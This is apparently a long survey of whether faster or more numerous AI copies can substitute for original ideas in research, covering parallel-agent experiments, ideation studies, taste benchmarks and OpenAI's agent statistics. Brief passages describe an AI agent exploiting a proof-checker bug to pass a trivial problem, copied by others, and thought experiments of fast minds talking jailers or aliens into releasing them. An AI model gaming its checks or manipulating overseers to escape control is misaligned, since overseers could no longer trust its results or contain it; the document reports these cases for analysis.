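| Workers | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
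| 8, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers that built on one another's solutions scored far higher than one worker, but their score was barely distinguishable from that of four (the standard errors are about 3.5 points). Eight workers that shared nothing scored close to a single worker.

In the same table, eight workers running for three hours used as much GPU time as one worker running for 24, and did at least as well. At 144 GPU-hours, the eight workers were 7.5 points ahead. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the network task, where doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score by 0.7 points, while adding a second agent for 6 hours raised it by 5.4. A faster agent is in much the same position as one with a longer session, so the hundredfold gain from a hundredfold speed-up depends on the agent using the extra time well, which current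 agents often fail to do.

AI agents tend to get stuck. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) followed eight independent agents on one research problem and found that they settled into five "idea basins" and stayed there. Its remedy is to copy the agent's files to several new instances with empty contexts, let each work for a while, and continue from the best. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents beat one by 21 percent on a programming problem but did no better on a model-training task. Agents that could communicate still plateaued, but on another problem, a team that periodically discarded its working memory finished 15 percent ahead of parallel agents that didn't. A single fast agent could get this benefit of copies by clearing its context and starting afresh eight times in a row, if someone designed it to do so.

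The kind of task matters at least as much as the size of the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On a planning game where each move constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Splitting the budget left each agent with less computation for reasoning, and messages between agents carried only part of the information that a single agent would have retained.

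The work of communicating also grows faster than the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, and *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text its teams processed grew with the square of their size. Performance first rose and then fell as the teams grew. Larger teams can still do better, though. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that organized themselves into three groups found seven improvements to a model's training in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100.

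Researchers disagree about whether teams need a manager. Kim and colleagues found that agents working separately multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, teams with a manager did worse than teams without one on all three tasks shown, because workers waited for instructions and never heard from each other. The likely explanation for the difference is that when a program already scores every attempt, a manager has few errors left to catch and mainly causes delay.

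*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence, and whether that number keeps rising as the team grows or reaches a ceiling. Trammell proposes a larger test that would give growing populations of agents a fixed time to make a small language model train more efficiently, find the point where extra agents mostly repeat work, and see how far better coordination tools can raise it. Wang and colleagues have run something like the first part of this test with up to 100 agents. Splitting the 100 agents into ten teams was itself a small advance in parallelization technology, and it cost nothing. Greenblatt's forecast involves 200 times as many instances, and nobody has yet measured how many of them a laboratory could use.

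## When speed and copies can stand in for an original idea

A laboratory that ran many copies of a model would get many more attempts at every problem, but each attempt would still come from the same model. Extra hardware can replace originality only if enough ordinary attempts add up to an original idea; otherwise, originality is a separate advantage.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined greatly speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that only thinks faster. Strong superhumanity, he wrote, would be better in some deeper way, which he admitted was hard to describe.

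Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, could be dangerous. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would have years to come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. The prisoner needs only more time because people can already persuade and deceive one another, whereas a sped-up dog would also need abilities it lacks.

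### What extra speed changes

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines a society of simulated people and considers how speeding it up would look from inside and outside. If a faster computer speeds up the people and their surroundings equally, they have the same thoughts in the same order and notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders might receive a century of the society's inventions in a year and soon find its affairs too quick to follow, though for a while they could record events and study them in slow motion. If the computer instead adds more people at the same speed, the society may invent things faster, but no individual becomes more intelligent.

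If the mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each thing it observes, which Hutter expects to improve its decisions, but it gets less information per hour of thought. A physicist who thinks 50 times faster and receives one measurement a day has the equivalent of 50 days to think about each one. That is plenty of time to catch mistakes and compare known theories, but it may not be enough to find a new one.

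Hutter uses games to show how much speed could achieve. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and once a player knows it, neither speed nor intelligence helps further. Chess has one too, and a program could in principle find it without understanding chess, by following every line of play to the end. But no computer that people could build would finish that search, so at any realistic speed a chess program depends on choosing well which moves to examine. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute force fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, and that the big gains have come from better ways of narrowing the search.

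Human experts also narrow the search. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), novices reason carefully through their options but often do badly because they can't tell which facts matter. An experienced firefighter recognizes a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do, because he has a better mental representation of fires. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) goes further and argues that a new concept can make it possible to think about some patterns for the first time. On this view, a dog would never prove a theorem even if it lived for a thousand years, because it lacks the concepts needed to state one.

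### Could speed get there in the end?

Bostrom accepted that the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", the tasks that each is especially good at. But according to *Superintelligence 5*, he held that their "indirect reach" is the same. For example, if a fast mind could not solve a problem, it could spend a few centuries of its own time designing a mind able to solve it.

This answers Vinge only for minds that can do AI research. He allowed that a dog's mind might do better at high speed if it were cleverly rewired, but the dog could not do the rewiring. AI systems already help speed up AI research, so they may be able to design more original successors. That could still take years, and until then they cannot do what those successors could.

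The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines what people could do with vastly more time. Humanity, which has an average IQ of 140, sees stars flicker at one bit a second for about a month and a half. The 4.2 million bits form a picture of another universe, and the next arrives ten years later. By the third picture, scientists have a good though incomplete theory of that universe's physics. People learn the aliens' psychology, trick them into granting internet access and build machines in their world. This takes half a billion years, or three days for the aliens, so ten years of human work fits into about five milliseconds of alien time.

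Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The story makes a good case that a shortage of data need not stop a mind with enough time to think. It is a poor test of speed alone, because Yudkowsky also makes people smarter and has almost the whole civilization work on the problem. He assumes that they can invent whatever mathematics they need, which is the ability in dispute. His scientists can also reject bad theories quickly, because they show students only the first 32 rows of a picture and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

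The historical evidence on whether more researchers can make up for a lack of genius is weak. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The participant guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total number of major advances would have barely changed. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment was fairly simple and earned a Nobel Prize, while later ones required stacks of almost perfect layers. Lists of great advances may also include only a few names per generation, regardless of how many advances were made.

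### The arithmetic of many tries

Much of the dispute depends on how likely a single try is to succeed. If each try independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea, the chance that 3 million tries all fail is 0.999999 to the power of 3 million, or about 5 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 95 percent, and the average number of successes is three.

If each try takes a person a day, 1,000 specialists would need more than eight years to make 3 million tries. Greenblatt's 20,000 instances, working at 50 times human speed, would do a million days of human work every day and finish in three days. The specialists might think the result came from a brilliant idea.

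Someone still has to recognize the right answer. A checker that wrongly passes 0.1 percent of failures returns about 3,000 false hits along with the three true ones. If an expert needs an hour to examine each, sorting them takes a year and a half of full-time work. More tries don't improve the ratio, because false hits grow as fast as true ones. A second checker with the same error rate would cut the false hits to about three, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's.

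A better researcher needs fewer tries and so gets fewer false hits. If one try in a thousand succeeded, 3,000 tries would give the same 95 percent chance of success, and the original checker would return three false hits instead of 3,000. A laboratory without a reliable checker therefore gains more from better ideas than from more ideas.

Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the model lacks a concept the problem requires, so that no copy can succeed. Otherwise, each try has a one in 500,000 chance of success. The average chance per try is still one in a million, but 3 million tries now produce a success only about half the time, and more tries cannot raise this above 50 percent. For Vinge's dog, the chance per try is presumably zero, so a thousand years makes no difference.

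### Systems that generate and select

Many search systems need far fewer tries because they reward partial success. Suppose an idea requires three steps, and each try at a step has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. If a try counts only when all three steps are right, success takes a million tries on average. If a checker can confirm each step separately, success takes about 100 tries per step, or 300 altogether.

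Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches in this way. A language model proposes changes to a program, a checker runs and scores the new versions, and the system uses the best ones as starting points for more proposals. One result was a method of multiplying two four-by-four complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Mathematicians had looked for such improvements for decades, so the result is arguably original, even if most of the proposals that led to it were ordinary.

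Selection of this kind only works if partly correct ideas score better than bad ones. In the chessboard puzzle, a researcher who has half of the colouring argument can't place any more dominoes than one who has none of it. A system that scored proposals by the number of dominoes placed would get stuck at 30, and the scores would not show that colour mattered.

A model also wastes tries if it keeps proposing familiar ideas. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by telling the model less about the task. The model first reads a shortened description and proposes an idea, with a research paper to support it. It then reads the full description and writes a program, which a checker runs and scores.

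They tested this with five models on 12 tasks, including predicting brain activity and planning spacecraft trajectories. They defined creativity as originality times utility times non-obviousness. Originality here measures how rarely the model itself produces an idea, so a rare proposal may already be known in the field. When the prompt gave limited information, average non-obviousness, as judged by a language model, was 0.71, compared with 0.61 when the same prompt included the full description. The average utility of the top 1 percent of proposals was 0.57 with limited information and 0.52 with the full description, a difference about as large as the standard errors. The evidence is therefore stronger that the ideas became less obvious than that the best ones became more useful.

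To choose which proposals to test, Xu and colleagues trained another model on 40,733 earlier proposals and their results. When this model discarded the lower-ranked half of the new proposals, it kept 82 percent of the most useful 5 percent. A laboratory would then need about 12 tests to find one of these top proposals, instead of 20. This is an improvement in research taste, but it required some 3,400 tested proposals for each task, which a field where one experiment takes a year could not supply.

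Heavy searching can also expose flaws in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers. After such a discovery, the checker's usual error rate no longer applies, and almost every answer that passes could be false.

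A model can improve by training on the results of its own successful searches. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to look further ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network on the search results gave the next search better guesses to start from. Genewein and colleagues think developers may be able to do something similar with language models by training each one on the best results of the previous one's long reasoning. If this raised the chance of success per try from one in a million to one in a thousand, the new model could find in 3,000 tries what had taken 3 million. Some of what looks like a separate talent for original ideas may therefore come from training on the results of earlier searches.

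### The abstraction barrier

A model might still be unable to find some ideas, however long it searches, because it lacks the concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis, the "abstraction barrier", which comes from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. AI models learn mainly from text written by people who have already divided the world into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because this takes an agent that experiences the world and can connect physical reality to symbols. If he is right, models can combine human concepts faster and more thoroughly than people do, but cannot add fundamentally new ones.

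Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reach general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. This is plausible, but nobody in Newton's time reached those theories either, because people needed more than two centuries of intermediate theories and experiments to get there. A fairer test would be whether the model could find the next step, such as calculus, and then the one after that.

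Yudkowsky's example of the falling apple suggests the opposite conclusion, but it involves a different kind of mind. His superintelligence resembles an ideal reasoner that considers every possible theory and favors the simple ones, while Lerchner is concerned with systems that learn from human concepts. Yudkowsky's superintelligence might find general relativity quickly even if the systems Lerchner describes never could.

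Einstein described scientific discovery as a "Jump" from experience to a principle that doesn't follow logically from it. One prominent argument is that language models can't make this jump because they have no physical contact with the world. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) replies that one documented case would refute this universal claim. But one case would not show that models could make such jumps often.

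As of July 2026, physics offered no example of AI making the most ambitious kind of discovery, a new mathematical framework. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. It lists AI predictions of how proteins fold as new solutions and a candidate formula for the concentration of dark matter as a new law. For new frameworks, where the human examples include calculus and field theory, it has only a question mark. This is consistent with the abstraction barrier, but developers have also built many of the most prominent systems to predict accurately rather than to find principles. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this emphasis to human incentives and practical choices.

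Even if the barrier holds for each instance, Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of fast instances might go far beyond human ability. This could work for the many problems that existing concepts can solve, but not for problems that require a concept every copy lacks. For these, an AI might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them in the physical world. Its progress would then depend on the pace of experiments, and faster thinking would help much less.

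### Turning computing power into better researchers

Developers can also spend computing power on a more capable model instead of more tries. In an estimate for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that after AI has fully automated AI research, each tenfold increase in effective compute would raise AI's rank among human professionals 20-fold, as well as triple the number of copies and make each 1.25 times as fast.

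Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th is a tenfold rise in rank. To extend the scale past first place, Greenblatt imagines many Earths and asks how many it would take to produce one person as good as the AI. The table starts from his forecast for the moment of full automation. His median guess for software progress in the year after that is six tenfold steps.

| Tenfold steps | Instances | Speed, times human | Equivalent human workers | Skill at AI research |
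|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | 10th best on Earth |
| 1 | 60,000 | 63 | 3.8 million | best of 2 Earths |
| 2 | 180,000 | 78 | 14 million | best of 40 |
| 3 | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million | best of 800 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 122 | 200 million | best of 16,000 |
| 5 | 4.9 million | 153 | 740 million | best of 320,000 |
| 6 | 15 million | 191 | 2.8 billion | best of 6.4 million |

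Greenblatt rounds the final quantities up to 20 million instances at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. He doesn't put all the computing power into quality, partly because some work gains more from extra workers and partly because smaller models train faster.

The number of equivalent workers grows about 2,800-fold, but the parallelization penalty would reduce the benefit. At a lambda of 0.5, 729 times as many copies make 27 times the progress. If each copy also runs 3.8 times as fast, the combined gain is about a hundredfold on the thinking part of the work.

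The benefit of better researchers is harder to estimate. Greenblatt points out that the best scientists at an AI company make much better use of computing power for experiments than the median ones. So he doesn't expect the returns to better researchers to stop just above the level of the best human, but he accepts that they may diminish steeply soon after that.

Greenblatt also suspects that ranks understate the improvement far above the human level, and prefers to measure it in standard deviations. Each tenfold step adds about 1.2 standard deviations, so six steps add 7.2. In a profession of 2 million people, an AI that began slightly below the best human would end up about six standard deviations above that person, or 11 above the median. If ability followed a bell curve that far, it would take more than 10^21 Earths to produce such a person, compared with 6.4 million under the ranking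 method. He does not take this literally, because human variation probably extends only seven to nine standard deviations above the median. But the choice of scale makes an enormous difference, and there are no human examples at that level to show which scale is right.

The data behind the 1.2 are also thin. Greenblatt compares OpenAI's GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which he thinks had 10 to 30 times less effective compute. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, 1.2 higher on a law school entrance exam and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. Rough comparisons with human brain size suggest larger gains, of 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold step. The exams all have answer keys, so better scores are only indirect evidence of skill at questions that nobody has answered.

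## How original AI is in research without a ready check

Most scientific questions have no known answer to check an idea against. A new explanation of depression may take years to test, and even a modest idea in computer science can take weeks to try out. Researchers therefore usually measure AI's originality in such fields by asking experts to rate its ideas before anyone tests them. One team also paid people to carry the ideas out, and the lead that the AI's ideas had held in the initial ratings disappeared.

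### Ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024, the Stanford computer scientists Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model. Their study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, involved more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers who did not know where an idea came from judged the model's ideas significantly more novel. On average, they also found the model's ideas more exciting and expected them to work better.

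Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas that looked better led to better research. They recruited 43 researchers, who carried out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose preferred topics, such as factual accuracy or computer programming, and received a random idea from those topics without learning its source. Researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, then scored the papers and code on a scale of 1 to 10.

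| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Harsher reviewers in the second round cannot explain this, because the human ideas kept almost the same scores on three of the four.

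It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. They scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects the differences could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, the differences were statistically significant on every measure except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the comparison by project is safer.

Novelty ratings may have fallen, even though running an experiment does not change whether someone has had the idea before, because a finished paper shows exactly what a method does. A proposal that sounded new may turn out to be a small variation on something familiar. The first reviewers were probably also responding in part to how the AI ideas were written.

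The early ratings were generally a poor guide to the later ones, with mostly weak correlations between them. The AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less.

The 2024 study measured how original the ideas seemed to experts, and the follow-up measured how good they were after competent people carried them out. Neither tested whether an AI can do the experiments itself. The ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Most later studies still rate ideas on paper, so the same warning applies to them.

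### Hypotheses judged by the authors of the papers

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle its authors were trying to solve, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. A filter removed puzzles and background that gave those hypotheses away. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from what was left.

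Each author received the five AI hypotheses that differed most from one another, rated them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt each one. About one scientist for every 18 preprints took part, 6,749 in total, and they gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They resembled non-respondents in every respect Bao and colleagues could check, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

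Nineteen of the models were chat models, which answer without first reasoning at length. Their hypotheses for each paper were very similar, much as copies of one model tend to give similar answers. The five reasoning models differed more from the chat models, from the human authors and from each other. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models cover as wide a range of ideas as people do.

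All the models were weak at proposing null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, for example that a popular supplement does not improve memory. Bao and colleagues write in their summary that no model proposes these spontaneously. Their detailed results show only that every model, including research agents that could search the web, proposed them less often than scientists, who did so infrequently themselves.

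Bao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training data. Scientists seldom publish experiments that find no effect, and knowledge of what does not work mostly stays in lab notebooks and conversations. Proposing a good null hypothesis also requires knowing what a field expects. Nobody would care that shoe size has no effect on memory, but the same claim about a supplement that millions take could be valuable.

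This weakness may limit originality less than the paper's title suggests. A developer could ask a model for null hypotheses, and the survey tested only what models propose without being asked for them. It would be harder to teach a model which missing effects would surprise people.

In the ratings, each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to adopt an idea, compared with only 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Willingness to adopt an idea is therefore a poor measure of originality, because a very original hypothesis will usually look unfamiliar and may look improbable.

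AI ideas scored lowest in the social sciences on novelty, feasibility and probability. According to Bao and colleagues, this may be because social scientists often disagree about how to interpret their subject, which leaves a model with no consensus to imitate.

The survey measured how original the hypotheses seemed to researchers who had written related work, and nobody tested the hypotheses. The models that Bao and colleagues name for extracting and judging ideas, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. If the 26 models are about as old, the results describe AI about a year or more behind the best systems of late 2026.

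Bao and colleagues also looked for effects on science as a whole in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. In medicine and the social sciences, the share of abstracts that report a null result had been rising, but it fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing fits their concern that AI steers scientists away from null results. But scientists also use AI to write abstracts, and a model may drop a null result while polishing the text, without having influenced the research.

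### A preference for combining things

A model's ideas can all be good and still be of the same kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked for this pattern by comparing 11,683 ideas from published papers with ideas that models generated from similar starting points. Half of the comparison was about why a study was worth doing, and half was about its method.

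The papers came from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, Chen and colleagues identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to a model and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted every idea, human or AI, into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. On a sample of 150 papers, this sorting closely matched the judgment of two of the researchers.

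Only 12.1 percent of the human ideas set out to connect separate lines of research, compared with 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Similarly, 5.1 percent of the human ideas relied mainly on combining or unifying existing approaches, compared with 22.5 to 38.7 percent of the AI ideas. People more often changed something specific. In a closer look at two of the models, "replace" described the central step of 9.1 percent of the human ideas and 0.9 percent of the AI ideas, while "integrate" described that of 2.4 percent of the human ideas and 34.2 percent of the AI ideas.

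Suppose the earlier studies are all about how language models handle long documents. A typical AI proposal might combine the search method from one study with the memory system from another. In a typical human proposal, the researcher might point out that one component uses a sentence's position as a measure of its importance, and suggest separating the two.

Chen and colleagues used normalized entropy to measure how evenly the ideas were spread across the seven categories. The formula is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 7, where pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i. It equals 1 when every category has the same share and 0 when all the ideas fall into one. For motivations, the human ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

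The task may have produced some of this gap. Asking a model to find gaps across a handful of papers strongly hints that it should connect them. Human authors chose their own reading and had months to discard their first thoughts, and the comparison included only their ideas that passed peer review. Chen and colleagues reworded the request and gave two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, but the preference for combining persisted. They did not test what models propose after weeks of failed experiments, which is when a researcher often discovers what needs replacing.

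The two 2026 studies seem to conflict on the effect of reasoning. Bao and colleagues found a wider range of ideas among reasoning models, while Chen and colleagues found that letting a model reason first made its ideas more uniform. With reasoning switched on, the share of ideas that set out to connect lines of research rose from 49.7 to 71.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2 to 59.1 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

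Both findings can be true, because a reasoning model could propose hypotheses about more varied subjects and still arrive at each by joining two existing approaches. Bao and colleagues compared different models and measured how far apart their hypotheses were in meaning. Chen and colleagues counted types of idea and changed only one setting in each model, which makes their comparison cleaner, but they tested only two models, one of them very small.

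Chen and colleagues use "research taste" to mean the pattern of ideas a source produces, not its skill at choosing what to pursue, which they did not test. They also did not measure originality directly, since a combination can be highly original and a replacement can be routine. Still, their evidence suggests that running more copies of these models would mostly produce more combinations. The newest models they compared, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are from 2026, but none is among the most capable of late 2026.

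### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship program, set out to measure research taste in the sense of choosing well. The test is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, which is a matter of what *TastyBench* calls strategic taste. The researchers chose this field partly because many of its questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive, have no quick check.

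Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on 53 percent of comparisons, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent on the preferences they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77 percent of the time.

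In the August 2026 test, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models reliably, and Fable 5's 60 percent could be luck. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more convincing. The method may understate that gap, because Fable 5 saw both proposals side by side, while the human estimate compares scores that different people may have given. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, human agreement was 83 percent.

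The low score may come largely from one mistake in comparing proposals that address the same research question. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the shared question. A researcher might prefer a proposal that strays from the question if it leads to a more useful experiment. Better instructions or training could perhaps correct this mistake quickly.

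### Can agreement with experts measure originality?

TASTE rewards a model for agreeing with experts, so a model that chose better than the experts would lose points. Suppose the experts prefer the better proposal in 70 percent of the pairs. A model that always picked the better proposal would agree with them 70 percent of the time and score below the human estimate of 77 percent. Ordinary researchers can score higher than this model because they make the same mistakes as the experts.

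The true figure for TASTE is unknown because nobody has carried out the proposals. Si and colleagues found that ratings of ideas on paper were only weakly related to ratings of the finished work, which gives reason to doubt that the figure is very high.

The filtering also makes originality harder to measure. Baig and colleagues had to remove pairs on which researchers were unsure or gave similar scores, because otherwise the test would have had no reliable answers. But an unusual proposal is likely to divide researchers, so the filter tends to remove the cases where originality matters most. TASTE can test whether a model has the judgment of a competent colleague, but not whether it would recognize an important idea that most competent colleagues dismiss.

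Expert ratings are more useful for ruling out originality than for confirming it. If specialists recognize an idea as something their field already knows, it is not original, however fluently the model expressed it. If they call it novel, they may not know the earlier work, or the idea may be new because it is wrong. Researchers can learn whether it is also useful only from the results, and it takes even longer to learn whether other experts would soon have had the same idea.

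A model's agreement with experts can improve a great deal with training. Bao and colleagues first asked existing models to judge the hypotheses in their survey. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any measure, and most scores bunched in the upper middle of the scale. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same author had rated. It picked the hypothesis that the author considered more novel in 69 percent of new pairs from biology and 64 percent of those from social science. The best general-purpose model for predicting human preferences scored 49 percent on novelty.

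For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that when two reviewers compared the same pair of conference submissions, they preferred the same one 61 percent of the time. The reviewers were comparing whole papers and the model was comparing short hypotheses, so this does not make the trained model a better judge than a person. The model's result does suggest that a current model's poor taste may partly reflect a lack of suitable training. But the trained model learned the preferences that scientists hold now, including any blind spots they share.

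Training on results avoids that problem. Xu and colleagues trained a model to pick out promising proposals based on how earlier proposals had scored, not on expert opinion. The model could therefore learn to favor an idea that experts would have rejected, if similar ideas had worked before.

But this takes thousands of scored proposals, which fields with slow experiments lack. In cancer treatment, for example, even the published trials would be a biased sample, because failures often go unpublished. Even with good records, a model that learns from past results has little relevant evidence when an idea is unlike anything people have tried. Predicting results is therefore a promising way to develop research taste in fields with fast experiments, but it helps much less with recognizing a new kind of idea.

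### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Researchers at AI companies use AI agents in their daily work, which gives some evidence about how well the agents carry out ideas. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

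OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. The agents could still influence many decisions, because a decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines.

A second OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), followed in November with success rates for tasks that agents completed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

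| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, but some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison does not isolate improvements in the agents.

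These figures measure execution, so an agent could score 100 percent on all four rows without ever having proposed a project. Watching a training run takes patience and knowledge of what can go wrong, but seldom a new idea. The low rate for code that runs models doesn't show a lack of originality either, because the engineering can be hard even when everyone agrees on what to build.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers offer more direct evidence about ideas. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning poor machine-made work. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months. Agents can be worth that much without good judgment because they supply labor, a benefit that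 comes mostly from their speed and the number of copies running. Each researcher had agents running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day on average, and more than two thirds typically had at least four running at once at the busiest point of the day.

The researchers also described where the ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the ideas that OpenAI asked about. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Contributing to a working model is a more demanding test of an idea than a rating on paper. It is still unclear how much of each insight came from Codex, and whether the researchers would soon have reached it without help. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

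## How original AI is in mathematics and computer science

In mathematics, reviewers can confirm that an idea works by checking its proof. Many of the proofs that AI produced in 2026 come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows from the steps before it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

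Lean cannot show whose idea a proof was. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of open problems, credits a solution to AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It withheld credit in one case because an author thought it "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine reasoning. A more bitter case arose in September, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, mathematicians were already trading rumors about where the proof came from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

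Other authors give AI nearly all the credit. In November, three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. For decades, specialists had wanted a method this fast that makes no random choices. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

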